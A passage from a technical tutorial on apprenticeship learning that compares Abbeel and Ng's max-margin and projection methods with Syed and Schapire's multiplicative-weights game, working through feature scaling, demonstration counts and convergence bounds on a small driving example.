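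*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) gives a starker example. Five cells lie in a row, with rewards proportional to −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right, and the starting cell is random. The learner has a single feature, which indicates the middle cell. The best policy moves right and then alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image moves left and alternates between the two worst cells. Both policies have the same expectation for the middle cell, so a learner that matches the best policy on that feature may end up with its mirror image. In the worst case, the learner does better if the teacher demonstrates a weaker policy, which moves to the middle and then alternates between the third and fourth cells, because the mirror image of that policy is less harmful.

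Haug and colleagues call their measure of this danger the teaching risk. For a learner that sees only some of the features, it is the Euclidean length of the omitted part of the true weight vector. If the learner matches the visible features to within ε, its value differs from the demonstrator's by less than ε plus the teaching risk times the diameter of the full polytope, including the omitted features. If the match is exact, the actual distance between the two vectors of feature expectations can replace the diameter. In the comfort example the risk is 0.6 and the distance is 4, so the bound is 2.4, which equals the actual loss. Haug and colleagues propose that a teacher who knows the true weights give the learner more features, each time choosing the one that reduces the risk most. A designer who doesn't know the weights can still consider which missing feature might plausibly have the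 largest weight.

The simplex apprentice faces the same danger, but a positive game value gives it a margin that a matching apprentice lacks. Suppose comfort has weight a, and speed and safety share the remaining 1 − a in any nonnegative proportions. C's advantage on the listed features is then 1 − a. Comfort expectations lie between 0 and 5, so C can lose at most 5a on comfort, and it stays ahead of the demonstrator while a is below 1/6.

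Both papers also allow for a reward that the features can only approximate. Abbeel and Ng's loss is proportional to the largest error in any state. In Syed and Schapire's more explicit analysis, the guarantee holds only for a tolerance ε above 2ε_R/(1 − γ), where ε_R is the largest error in any state under the best weights in the simplex. An error of ε_R at every step adds up to ε_R/(1 − γ), and the bound doubles this because the approximation can overstate the apprentice's value and understate the demonstrator's. With γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 per step requires a tolerance above 1.

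A wrong sign also causes this kind of error. For the true weights (0.2, −0.8), C's reward is −0.36 per step, but every weight vector in the simplex gives 0.6. The error is 0.96, and with γ = 0.8 the term is 9.6. The guarantee is then worthless, because under these weights no policy in the driving problem is more than 1.8 worse than the demonstrator. The L1 ball can represent the same reward without error.

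### Choosing units

Multiplying the safety feature by 10, as a switch from centimetres to millimetres would, changes nothing on the road, but the simplex score becomes the smaller of x − 2 and 10(y − 2), where x and y are the speed and safety expectations in the old units. The best policy therefore moves from C to 4/7 C + 3/7 A, whose feature expectations are about (3.43, 2.14) in the old units.

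Multiplying safety by 10 makes the apprentice less careful because the apprentice maximizes its smallest margin. A safety gain of 0.14 now counts as 1.43, so a small real improvement in safety is enough, and the apprentice can use the rest to improve speed. Dividing safety by 10 has the opposite effect and leads to (2.14, 3.43). The apprentice stays above the demonstrator on both features in every case, but the units determine how it divides the improvement between them.

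When a shortfall is unavoidable, the effect of larger units reverses. For example, no policy can reach the demonstrator that faulty sensors placed at (4, 2). The best policy on the simplex was at (3.67, 1.67). Multiplying safety by 10 moves it to (3.52, 1.95), much closer to the demonstrator on safety, because the apprentice now counts each lost unit of safety ten times.

Rescaling doesn't affect exact matching, since two equal numbers remain equal in any unit. The mediocre demonstrator's match is still at (2, 2). But approximate matching depends on the units. For the demonstrator at (4, 2), the L2 solution moves from (3.6, 1.8) to about (3.5, 2). Even when an exact match exists, an algorithm that stops at a Euclidean distance of 0.1 allows a safety mismatch of up to 0.1 before rescaling but only 0.01 after it, both measured in the old units.

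*Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* (Neu and Szepesvári, 2007) criticises Abbeel and Ng's method for its sensitivity to feature scaling. To put numbers on the paper's example, suppose the demonstrator's feature expectations are (0, 1), the apprentice's are (−0.1, 1), and the two true weights are equal. The apprentice then earns 90 per cent of what the demonstrator earns. If the first feature is multiplied by 20 and the weights stay equal, the apprentice's vector becomes (−2, 1), and the apprentice loses as much as the demonstrator earns.

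This example is consistent with Abbeel and Ng's theorem. Multiplying the first feature by 20 while keeping the weights equal changes the reward. In the original units, the new weight on that feature is 20 times as large, far outside the set that the theorem covers. But the objection does show that a bound on the weights is meaningful only in particular units, so the bound is arbitrary if the designer picks the units arbitrarily.

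Neu and Szepesvári also tested the effect on 10 × 10 grids with five features and ten demonstrations of 100 steps each. The average error of Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm was 0.047 with the original features, 0.070 with the features multiplied by a random matrix, and 0.247 with noise added to the features. The first increase is small compared with the variation between runs, which had a standard deviation of 0.148 for the original features. Two of the three versions of Neu and Szepesvári's gradient method stayed below 0.02 with all three sets of features, but the plainest version reached 0.138 with the noisy ones. The error measures disagreement with the demonstrator's choice of actions, whereas Abbeel and Ng guarantee only a similar value.

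A reasonable default is to give every feature the same range. Syed and Schapire's three features each vary by ½ between their worst and best values. On the simplex, equal ranges mean that going from worst to best on any one feature could be worth as much as on any other. If the designer thinks that safety could matter ten times as much, multiplying the safety feature by 10 correctly expresses that belief.

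Adding a constant to a feature, by contrast, has no effect with either weight set, as long as every run lasts the same number of steps. Adding 0.2 to safety at every step raises every policy's safety expectation by 0.2 × 5 = 1, including the demonstrator's, so the margins stay the same. If a crash ended the run early, the constant would reward staying on the road.

Adding a constant to a feature can also change the solution when there is no demonstrator. For that case, Syed and Schapire set μ_E to zero and maximize the smallest feature expectation. In the small driving problem, the solution is again C. Adding 0.2 per step to safety changes it to ⅔C + ⅓A, whose feature expectations were (3.33, 2.33) before the addition.

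The paper's driving simulator has such an offset. The speed feature is never below ½ and the other two features are never above it, so speed cannot lower the worst-case value. Without a demonstrator, the apprentice drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road. A slower policy that also avoided collisions and stayed on the road would have had the same worst-case value, so the objective did not require the higher speed.

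### How many demonstrations to record

The designer can only estimate μ_E from m recorded runs, and both papers give a number that is large enough with probability at least 1 − δ. Abbeel and Ng's bound is

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ),

and Syed and Schapire's is

m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2k/δ), where ε′ is at most ε/3.

Take γ = 0.9, so that values can be as large as 10, and let the tolerance ε be 1 and δ be 0.05. Assume for now that the other approximation errors are zero, so ε′ = 1/3. The bounds then require about this many demonstrations:

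| Number of features k | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,800 | 7,900 |
| 9 | 10,600 | 10,600 |
| 64 | 100,000 | 14,000 |

The first, older bound has an extra factor of k, the number of features, while the second has an extra factor of 9 from dividing the tolerance by 3. The first is therefore smaller when there are fewer than nine features.

The factor k comes from the norm used to measure the estimate's error. Abbeel and Ng use Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded numbers is far from its expected value. For one feature between 0 and 1, the probability that the estimate is off by more than τ/(1 − γ) is at most 2exp(−2τ²m). For k features, the probability that at least one estimate is off by that much is at most k times this bound.

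Their algorithm matches in Euclidean distance, so they want the whole estimate to be within ε/2 of μ_E by that measure. The Euclidean length of a vector with k entries is at most √k times its largest entry in absolute value, so they require each feature to be accurate to ε/(2√k), which is 1/16 for k = 64 and ε = 1. The required number of runs grows with the inverse square of the accuracy, so the √k adds a factor of k to that number.

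Syed and Schapire need only the largest error among the features to be small. If the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, an error of at most ε′ in every feature shifts the demonstrator's estimated value by at most ε′. So an accuracy of 1/3 per feature is enough, however many features there are, and k remains only inside the logarithm. They also allow features between −1 and 1. Features between 0 and 1 have half that range, so the same calculation would give only a quarter as many runs, about 3,500 for k = 64.

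The same advantage seems to be available without the simplex. Syed and Schapire, citing a personal communication from Abbeel, believe that their better analysis also applies to the projection method, the simpler version of Abbeel and Ng's algorithm. Under Abbeel and Ng's L1 bound on the true weights, as on the simplex, only the largest error in any one feature matters. If some policy matches the estimate exactly, the apprentice's loss is at most that error plus the Euclidean distance at which the algorithm stops. Allowing ε/2 for each removes the factor k from the required number of runs, leaving about 1,600 for k = 64. An estimate outside the polytope needs a more careful argument, because the reachable point nearest to it in Euclidean distance can be further from μ_E on a single feature than the estimate is.

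Other errors use up part of the tolerance. By Abbeel and Ng's formula, stopping a recording after 44 steps changes each feature expectation by at most 0.1 when γ = 0.9. In Syed and Schapire's bound, a truncation error of 0.1 takes 0.2 from the tolerance and raises the number of demonstrations required for 64 features from 14,000 to 22,000. A representation error of 0.02 per step, on its own, raises it from 14,000 to 39,000. A representation error of 0.05 per step uses up the whole tolerance, so no number of demonstrations is enough. Adding negated copies of the features needs no further recording, because a feature and its negative have the same estimation error.

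In practice, far fewer demonstrations can be enough. Abbeel and Ng ran their algorithm on a 128 × 128 grid divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region, and came close to the demonstrator's performance with only a few recorded runs. They needed fewer still when they specified in advance which regions had nonzero reward, so pruning irrelevant features helps. In their driving experiment, they used a single two-minute recording for each driving style. The bounds must hold for every environment and every demonstrator, so they are a poor guide to how many demonstrations a particular task needs.

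### Results from 2025 and 2026

Moulin, Neu and Viano (2025), in *Optimistically Optimistic Exploration for Provably Efficient Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, give a bound on the number of demonstrator samples that does not depend on the number of features. They instead limit the Euclidean length of the weight vector and of each state's feature vector. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed then grows as W²/((1 − γ)²ε²), where W is the largest allowed length of the weights. The result covers any closed convex weight set, and W = 1 for both the L2 ball and the simplex. Each sample is the feature vector at one random time step, with later steps less likely.

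The number of samples required can still depend on the number of features, through the length of the feature vector. If all 64 features can be 1 at once, the vector can have length 8, which multiplies the number of samples by 8², or 64. In Abbeel and Ng's grid, exactly one feature is 1 at a time, so the length is 1 and the number of regions has no effect. The constants are also large. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and both lengths equal to 1, the proof as written requires over 170,000 samples to bring the estimation error down to 1. The result is therefore more useful for showing how the requirement grows than for deciding how many samples to record.

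Moulin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this growth from the features alone, even with known dynamics. Their hard case has a good and a bad state, and the demonstrator spends a fraction 1/2 + ε of its time in the good one, for some small ε. Telling which state is good takes on the order of 1/ε² samples. Recording the actions can help, because ordinary classification can then copy a deterministic demonstrator, and the number of samples it needs grows only as 1/ε.

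The number of demonstrations needed also depends on how much the demonstrator's results vary. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) gives a lower bound on this number proportional to σ²/ε², where σ² is the variance of the demonstrator's total reward. The apprentice may therefore need far fewer demonstrations from someone who earns almost the same reward in every run than from someone erratic.

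The counts from 2004 and 2007 assume that the designer has a model of the environment. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) prove that without such a model, knowing a class of rewards that contains the true one is in general not enough for efficient imitation. Moulin and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that the dynamics, like the reward, are linear in known features, and by letting the apprentice practise in the environment. Syed and Schapire sketch a way to estimate the dynamics from the demonstrations, but their bound on the number of runs then grows with the cube of the number of states.

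## Computing a policy with weights in the L2 ball

With the L2 ball, the best apprentice is the point of the feature-expectation polytope nearest to μ_E. Finding it directly would require describing the polytope, whose corners all come from deterministic policies. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a 128 × 128 grid with four actions per cell, which has 4¹⁶³⁸⁴ deterministic policies. But for any given weights, an ordinary planner can find the best policy, whose feature expectations lie as far as possible in the direction of the weights. Both of Abbeel and Ng's algorithms approach the nearest point by calling such a planner repeatedly with different weights.

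### The max-margin algorithm

Abbeel and Ng call their first version the max-margin method. It keeps a growing collection of policies and works as follows.

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations, μ⁽⁰⁾.
2. Find the weights w of length at most 1 under which the demonstrator beats every policy in the collection by the largest margin t. In symbols, t = max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of min over j of w·(μ_E − μ⁽ʲ⁾).
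3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for the reward w·φ, add it to the collection and go back to step 2.

Step 2, the inverse reinforcement learning step, produces a candidate reward that would explain why the demonstrator behaves differently from every policy found so far. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, a post on Arbital, describes the loop as a contest between a classifier and a mimic. The classifier separates the demonstrator from all earlier policies, and the planner, acting as the mimic, then searches for a new policy that the classifier would label as the demonstrator.

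For the mediocre demonstrator at (2, 2), the algorithm can start from F, which drives fast with no care and has feature expectations (4, 0). The weights that best separate the two points are (−0.71, 0.71), with a margin of 2.83. Under these weights the best policy is B, slow and very careful, at (1, 4). The weights that best separate the demonstrator from both F and B are (−0.8, −0.6). The demonstrator beats each policy by 0.4 under these weights, and any other weights of length 1 would reduce at least one margin. Since both weights are negative, the planner returns D, the standstill. The triangle with corners F, B and D contains (2, 2), so no weights separate the demonstrator from all three policies. The margin is 0 and the algorithm stops.

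The algorithm returns the whole collection of policies. For every w in the L2 ball, at least one of them has a value within ε of the demonstrator's or better, but which one depends on the unknown w. Abbeel and Ng give two ways to get a single policy from the collection. A designer can inspect the policies and choose an acceptable one, as Abbeel and Ng did after 30 iterations in their driving experiments. Alternatively, a second optimization can find the mixture of policies whose feature expectations are closest to μ_E, and these are within ε of it. By Carathéodory's theorem, a mixture of at most k + 1 policies is enough, so the designer also needs to inspect at most k + 1 policies.

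In the example the mixture is ⅜F + ½B + ⅛D, which matches the demonstrator exactly. One eighth of it is standstill, the least that any match can have. Inspection would be less satisfactory, because the algorithm never found C and the designer would have to choose among careless speeding, slow driving and blocking the lane.

### Finding the weights

Step 2 solves the same problem as a support vector machine, a classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary placed as far as possible from the nearest point on either side. One group contains only μ_E, with label 1, and the other contains the policies' feature expectations, with label −1. The weights are the unit vector perpendicular to the boundary. The boundary lies halfway between the two groups, so t is twice the distance from μ_E to the boundary.

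The search for w and t has a linear objective, and each policy adds one linear constraint. The L2 ball has a curved surface, however, so Abbeel and Ng need a quadratic program. A linear program would be enough if the limit on the weights were also linear, as with the L1 ball, the box or the simplex. One way to write the quadratic program is to find the shortest vector v that satisfies v·(μ_E − μ⁽ʲ⁾) ≥ 1 for every policy in the collection. The weights are then v divided by its length, and the margin is 1/‖v‖₂. In the second round of the example, v is (−2, −1.5), which has length 2.5, so the weights are (−0.8, −0.6) and the margin is 0.4.

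If the collection can already match μ_E exactly, no such v exists. If an off-the-shelf solver returns "infeasible" at this step, the task is therefore complete and the designer can stop.

### Why the L1 assumption does no harm

Abbeel and Ng acknowledge in a footnote that they assume ‖w*‖₁ ≤ 1 for the true weights w* but search the larger L2 ball. The guarantee survives because the Euclidean length of a vector is never more than its L1 norm. If the apprentice π̃ satisfies ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ε, then

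|w*·μ(π̃) − w*·μ_E| ≤ ‖w*‖₂ · ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂ ≤ ‖w*‖₁ · ε ≤ ε.

Searching the larger ball also means that the algorithm cannot stop too early.

### The projection method

The second version needs no quadratic program. Instead of comparing μ_E with the whole collection, it keeps a single point μ̄, which is the feature expectations of the current mixture. It starts with μ̄ = μ⁽⁰⁾ and repeats two steps. First, it sets w = μ_E − μ̄ and asks the planner for the best policy under these weights. If that policy has feature expectations μ′, the method then moves μ̄ along the line towards μ′ and stops at the point nearest to μ_E:

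μ̄_new = μ̄ + α(μ′ − μ̄), where α = (μ′ − μ̄)·(μ_E − μ̄) / ‖μ′ − μ̄‖₂².

The new policy enters the mixture with probability α, and the probabilities of all the others are multiplied by 1 − α. The loop ends when ‖μ_E − μ̄‖₂ ≤ ε. The weights no longer have length 1, but this doesn't affect an exact planner, because multiplying a reward by a positive constant leaves the best policy unchanged.

The algorithm starts from D at (0, 0), so the first weights are (2, 2). These weights give C a value of 12, A and B 10 each, F 8 and D 0, so the planner returns C. Then α = (3, 3)·(2, 2)/18 = ⅔, and μ̄ moves to (2, 2). The mixture ⅔C + ⅓D therefore matches the demonstrator exactly after one step.

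Other starting points lead elsewhere:

| Start | Policies the planner returns | Distance to the demonstrator | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | C | 2.83, 0 | ⅔C + ⅓D |
| A | B, D | 2.24, 0.71, 0 | 0.4A + 0.4B + 0.2D |
| F | B, D, B, D | 2.83, 0.40, 0.050, 0.015, 0.004 | about 0.38F + 0.50B + 0.12D |

Starting from F, the projection method alternates between B and D and approaches the exact mixture that the max-margin algorithm found after two planner calls. It cannot rebalance F and B after adding D to the mixture. With ε = 0.1, however, it would also stop after two calls.

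The starting policy also determines which policies a designer would get to inspect. The collection is D and C when the algorithm starts from D, and anyone would choose C. C does not appear from either of the other two starts in the steps shown.

### How many iterations the theory allows

Abbeel and Ng prove that both versions stop after at most

O( k/((1 − γ)²ε²) · log( k/((1 − γ)ε) ) )

iterations, where O(·) leaves out a constant factor. The proof shows that every planner call brings the mixture closer to μ_E by at least a certain proportion.

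Let r be the current distance from μ̄ to μ_E. With features between 0 and 1, each feature expectation lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so no two policies are further apart than L = √k/(1 − γ). Suppose that μ_E lies in the polytope. Some policy then has exactly the demonstrator's feature expectations, so the best policy under w = μ_E − μ̄ has at least the demonstrator's value. Geometrically, μ′ is at least as far from μ̄ in the direction of μ_E as μ_E itself is. Since μ′ is also at most L away, the line from μ̄ to μ′ cannot point too far to the side, and it must pass closer to μ_E than μ̄ does. The calculation gives

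r_new² ≤ r² · L²/(L² + r²).

The same inequality on values shows that α lies between 0 and 1, so the result is a mixture. The max-margin method uses the nearest point among all mixtures of its collection, which is at least as close, so the bound also holds for that method. Abbeel and Ng's printed lemma has k in the factor where it should have √k, but their proof of the theorem uses √k. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* also has √k in its version of the lemma.

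Each step shrinks r by a smaller proportion as r gets smaller. Until the algorithm stops, r is greater than ε, so Abbeel and Ng use the proportion at r = ε as a lower bound for every step. The logarithm comes from counting how many steps at that proportion take r from L down to ε.

For the small driving problem, L² is 50. With ε = 0.1, the formula in their proof allows about 43,000 iterations, while the runs traced above took one or two.

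### The gridworld experiment

Abbeel and Ng measured the speed of both versions on their 128 × 128 grid, which is divided into 64 regions with one feature each. The agent can move in four directions, but 30 per cent of the time the action fails and the agent makes a random move instead. Each region's true weight is zero with probability 0.9 and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The weights are then scaled to sum to 1, so they lie in the simplex, although the algorithm searches the whole L2 ball. The discount factor is 0.99, the demonstrator is optimal, and the algorithm receives the demonstrator's exact feature expectations.

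Over 30 iterations, averaged across 40 runs, the two methods converged at similar speeds, and the projection method did slightly better. It can do better even though the max-margin method makes the best use of the policies it has, because the two methods soon choose different weights and so get different policies from the planner.

Abbeel and Ng multiplied the distances by 1 − γ and plotted them on a scale from 0 to 0.04. Even without its logarithm and constant, the bound for a scaled distance of 0.04 is 64/0.04² = 40,000 iterations. Part of the excess arises because the proof allows the scaled feature expectations of two policies to be 8 apart. The agent is always in exactly one region, so each policy's scaled feature expectations sum to 1, and those of two policies are at most √2 apart. Correcting this reduces 40,000 to 1,250, which is still far more than 30.

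Abbeel and Ng also compared their algorithm with three simpler methods that learn actions directly. One repeats the demonstrator's action in any cell the demonstrator has visited and acts at random elsewhere. The other two use a single rule for each region, either copying the demonstrator's action frequencies there or always taking the demonstrator's most common action. All three needed far more demonstrations than their algorithm, and the two regional methods never reached the demonstrator's performance because one rule per region is too crude.

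### The projection method as Frank–Wolfe

Zahavy and colleagues recognised that the projection method is a case of the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, also known as the conditional gradient method. This algorithm dates from 1956 and minimizes a smooth convex function over a convex set. At each step it replaces the function with its linear approximation at the current point, finds the point in the set that minimizes this approximation, and moves part of the way toward that point.

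In apprenticeship learning, the set is the polytope and the function is half the squared distance to the demonstrator, ½‖x − μ_E‖₂². Its gradient at μ̄ is μ̄ − μ_E, which is −w, so minimizing the linear approximation means maximizing w·x over the polytope, which is the planner's task. The formula for α is an exact line search, which picks the best point between μ̄ and μ′. Zahavy and colleagues note that the name "projection method" is ironic, since Frank–Wolfe is attractive because it avoids computing a projection onto the polytope.

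The standard analysis of Frank–Wolfe gives a bound of order k/((1 − γ)²ε²) on the number of steps, without Abbeel and Ng's logarithm. The same improvement follows from taking reciprocals in the inequality above, which gives 1/r_new² ≥ 1/r² + 1/L². Each step therefore adds at least 1/L² to 1/r². After n steps r is at most L/√n, so L²/ε² steps are enough to bring it down to ε. In the driving problem with ε = 0.1, this lowers the bound from 43,000 steps to 5,000.

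*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) connects this with the game between a policy player and a weight player. Frank–Wolfe corresponds to a game in which the weight player always picks the weights that would have done best against the policies so far, and the policy player responds with the best policy for those weights. Other rules for the weight player give other apprenticeship algorithms.

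### Demonstrators on the boundary

The Frank–Wolfe literature also explains when the projection method is slow. If the target is in the interior of the polytope, like the mediocre demonstrator at (2, 2), the error shrinks by at least a constant factor per step (a linear rate). A demonstrator who is optimal for some nonzero reward is on the boundary, where convergence can be much slower.

The fast demonstrator at (4, 0.5) lies on the edge between F and A. Starting from D, the planner returns A and then F, and the distance falls from 4.03 to 0.49 and then to 0.060. D still has a probability of 1.5 per cent, which keeps μ̄ slightly to the left of the edge. The planner then alternates between A and F, which lie almost directly above and below μ̄, so each step moves μ̄ up or down but hardly any closer to the edge. The next two distances are 0.058 and 0.057, and reaching 0.01 takes about 600 steps.

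*Conditional Gradient Methods* (2022) gives the general explanation for this zigzagging. As the algorithm approaches a face of the polytope, no corner lies in roughly the right direction any more, so its moves get worse. *On the Global Linear Convergence of Frank-Wolfe Optimization Variants* (Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi, 2015) cites results from around 1970 showing that, under some regularity conditions, the squared distance cannot fall substantially faster than 1/n in such cases.

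Zahavy and colleagues recommend away steps as a remedy. Besides moving towards a new policy, the algorithm can move away from a bad one already in the mixture by reducing its probability. In the example, a single away step from D after the first two steps cuts the distance from 0.060 to 0.0002. The resulting algorithm was the first for apprenticeship learning with a proven linear rate, which means the number of iterations grows only with log(1/ε).

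Convergence can still be slow, because the rate depends on the shape of the polytope. The new bound on the squared distance shrinks by a factor of e^(−ρ) per step, where ρ = (1 − γ)²c²/(8k) and c is the smallest distance between a face and the convex hull of the corners outside it. In the driving pentagon, c is 0.32, the distance from A to the line between F and C, so ρ is only 0.00025. For the fast demonstrator and ε = 0.1, the new bound gives about 30,000 steps, worse than the 5,000 from the ordinary analysis. For ε = 0.01 it is better, at 48,000 steps against 500,000.

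The advantage was clearer in experiments. Zahavy and colleagues ran both methods ten times each on a 5 × 5 grid and a driving simulator, and away steps gave a smaller mismatch in both environments. The gap widened when they used more computation for planning and for estimating feature expectations.

The max-margin algorithm doesn't zigzag in this example, because it chooses all the probabilities afresh in each round. Once it has A and F, it can match the fast demonstrator exactly with ½A + ½F. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi call this method fully-corrective Frank–Wolfe and prove that it converges linearly on polytopes.

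### When the estimate lies outside the polytope

When no policy can reach the estimate of μ_E, the projection method needs two changes. The first is to limit α to the range from 0 to 1, as Zahavy and colleagues do. For the faulty-sensor demonstrator at (4, 2), policies A and C tie for best when the method starts from D. Without the limit, if the planner returns A, the formula gives α = 18/17, which would put a negative probability on D.

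The stopping rule also changes. The nearest reachable point to (4, 2) is 0.45 away, so with ε = 0.1 the original test never succeeds. A better test uses the Frank–Wolfe gap, w·(μ′ − μ̄), which is an upper bound on how much further half the squared distance could fall. Most of the computation it needs is already done in the planning step. At the nearest point, (3.6, 1.8), the gap is zero.

### Which step costs most

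Each iteration finds weights, solves a planning problem and computes the new policy's feature expectations. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* bounds the computation for each step separately, both for a quantum computer and for an ordinary computer that can only sample from the environment. On the ordinary computer, only the bound for planning grows with the number of states and actions. That bound grows as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, while the bounds for finding weights and estimating feature expectations grow as 1/ε⁶. In the quantum version, the bound for finding weights grows fastest as the tolerance shrinks, at 1/ε²⁴.

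The analysis also covers a planner that is only approximately optimal. With w = μ_E − μ̄ left unscaled, the planner's error must be below ε², which is 0.01 for ε = 0.1. The error must be this small because the reward is small near the end, and a less accurate planner could miss the remaining improvement.

In a large environment with few features and a model that makes feature expectations quick to compute, planning will probably take most of the computing time. Lacoste-Julien and Jaggi advise doing more work between planner calls when those calls are slow, which favours the max-margin version. Its quadratic program has only k weights and one constraint per policy found, however many states the environment has.

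## Computing a policy with weights in the simplex

When the weights lie in the simplex, the best apprentice is the policy with the largest minimum feature margin. Syed and Schapire look for it with a repeated game, which uses the same planner as the L2 methods but a different rule for choosing the weights. A year later, Syed and colleagues replaced the loop with a single linear program.

### A game with one row per feature

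In the zero-sum game, the policy player picks π, the weight player picks w, and the policy player receives w·(μ(π) − μ_E) from the weight player. The game matrix has one row for each feature and one column for each deterministic policy, and its entries are the feature margins. For the fast demonstrator at (4, 0.5) it looks like this:

| Margin | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0 | −3 | −1 | −4 | 0 |
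| Safety | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A mixed policy is a probability distribution over the columns, and a weight vector in the simplex is a probability distribution over the rows. Syed and Schapire say they moved from a ball to the simplex because this turns the max-min objective into a standard matrix game. The game here has value 0, because no policy is faster than the demonstrator, so the smallest margin can't be positive, and A achieves 0.

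The usual way to solve a matrix game is a linear program with one variable per column. That works for five columns, but a 48 × 48 grid with four actions has 4²³⁰⁴ deterministic policies, each of which is a column. Syed (2010), in *Reinforcement Learning Without Rewards*, recommends Freund and Schapire's multiplicative weights algorithm for games with few rows and a huge number of columns. The algorithm stores one number per row and needs only a way to find the best column for given weights, which here is ordinary planning.

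### The multiplicative weights algorithm, line by line

Syed and Schapire call their version Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning, or MWAL. The designer fixes the number of rounds, T, in advance.

1. Set β = 1/(1 + √(2 ln k / T)), a number slightly below 1 that controls the size of the steps.
2. Give every feature the same weight, 1/k.
3. Ask the planner for the best policy under the current reward w·φ.
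4. Compute that policy's feature expectations and subtract the demonstrator's to get the margins dᵢ.
5. Rescale each margin to gᵢ = ((1 − γ)dᵢ + 2)/4, which lies between 0 and 1 when the features lie between −1 and 1.
6. Multiply each weight wᵢ by β to the power gᵢ, and divide all the weights by their sum.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 until T rounds are complete. Return the mixed policy that picks each of the T policies with probability 1/T.

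Since β is below 1, a feature with a large margin loses more weight in step 6 than a feature with a small one. After the division, weight shifts towards the features on which the latest policy did worst compared with the demonstrator, so the next policy must do better on those features to earn a high reward.

The planner may be approximate. If each policy is within ε_P of optimal for its reward, the final guarantee drops by ε_P, and errors of up to ε_F in the apprentice's feature expectations lower it by another 2ε_F. MWAL's weights always sum to 1, so its reward doesn't shrink the way the projection method's does, and the planner doesn't have to become more accurate towards the end.

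### A run against the fast demonstrator

With T = 100, β is about 0.895. With weights (½, ½), the planner returns C, which has value 3, while A and B each have value 2.5. C's margins are −1 for speed and 2.5 for safety, which rescale to 0.45 and 0.625 when γ = 0.8. The speed weight becomes 0.5 × 0.895^0.45 = 0.476, and the safety weight becomes 0.5 × 0.895^0.625 = 0.466. Dividing each by their sum gives new weights of 0.505 and 0.495.

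The policy C remains best until the speed weight passes ⅔. At that point A, which is fast but takes little care, overtakes it.

| Round | Speed weight | Safety weight | Best policy | Margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | C | (−1, 2.5) |
| 2 | 0.505 | 0.495 | C | (−1, 2.5) |
| 3 | 0.510 | 0.490 | C | (−1, 2.5) |
| 36 | 0.664 | 0.336 | C | (−1, 2.5) |
| 37 | 0.668 | 0.332 | A | (0, 0.5) |
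| 100 | 0.706 | 0.294 | A | (0, 0.5) |

The planner returns C 36 times and A 64 times, so the apprentice is 0.36C + 0.64A, with feature expectations (3.64, 1.72). It falls 0.36 short on speed, although a perfect solution would have no shortfall. A longer run reduces the shortfall to 0.11 with T = 1,000 and to 0.03 with T = 10,000. With T = 10, the planner returns C every time and the shortfall is 1.

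The rounds also bound how far the average policy could be from the best one. Its smallest margin, −0.36, is a lower bound on the game value. For any fixed weight vector, the best advantage a policy can achieve is an upper bound, and for the weights in round 100 it is 0.294 × 0.5 = 0.15. A designer who doesn't know the game value can stop when the two bounds are close enough.

In this run the last policy is better than the average, because A alone loses nothing on speed. Syed and Schapire point out that at least one policy in the mixture always meets the guarantee by itself, but which one may depend on the unknown weights. Syed proves that in some games the last policy is eventually good enough, but does not say how many rounds this takes.

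Syed and colleagues give the algorithm without the rescaling in step 5, which makes every step 4/(1 − γ) = 20 times as large for the same β. The larger steps help a lot in this example. The planner returns C twice and A 98 times, which reduces the speed shortfall to 0.02. But the proof requires the numbers in the exponent to be between 0 and 1, so anyone who takes larger steps should check the two bounds on the game value during the run.

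One round is enough against the mediocre demonstrator at (2, 2). The planner again starts with C, whose margins are now (1, 1). Because the margins are equal, the weights don't change, and the planner returns C in every later round.

### Why the number of rounds grows with log k

Syed and Schapire guarantee that the apprentice's value is at least V(π_E) + v* − ε after

T ≥ 9 ln k / (2(ε′(1 − γ))²)

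rounds, where ε′ is at most ε/3, as in their bound on the number of demonstrations.

The proof has two parts. First, the policy in each round t is the best one for the weights w_t, so its advantage w_t·d_t is at least v*, and so is the average advantage over all rounds. Second, because the true weights are fixed while w_t changes, the proof has to show that no single weight vector, used in every round, would have made the average advantage much smaller. The weight player's regret is the most that any such vector would have lowered the average. The vector that lowers it most puts all its weight on the feature where the average policy has its smallest margin. If the regret is small, even that margin is close to v* or above it.

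Syed limits the regret with the relative entropy, Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/w_t,ᵢ), which measures how far the current weights w_t are from a fixed vector w. It is never negative. At the uniform start it is at most ln k, and it equals ln k when w has all its weight on one feature. Whenever w would have been substantially worse for the apprentice than w_t, the update moves the weights closer to w and the relative entropy falls. It can fall by ln k in total at most, which limits how often this can happen. With the β in step 1, the average regret, measured in rescaled margins, is at most

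√(2 ln k / T) + ln k / T.

The number of features k affects the bound only through the starting distance ln k. It doesn't affect the size of a single round's payoff, because w·d is a weighted average of the margins and so never exceeds the largest one. In the L2 analysis, the distance between two policies can be √k/(1 − γ), and squaring it produces a factor of k.

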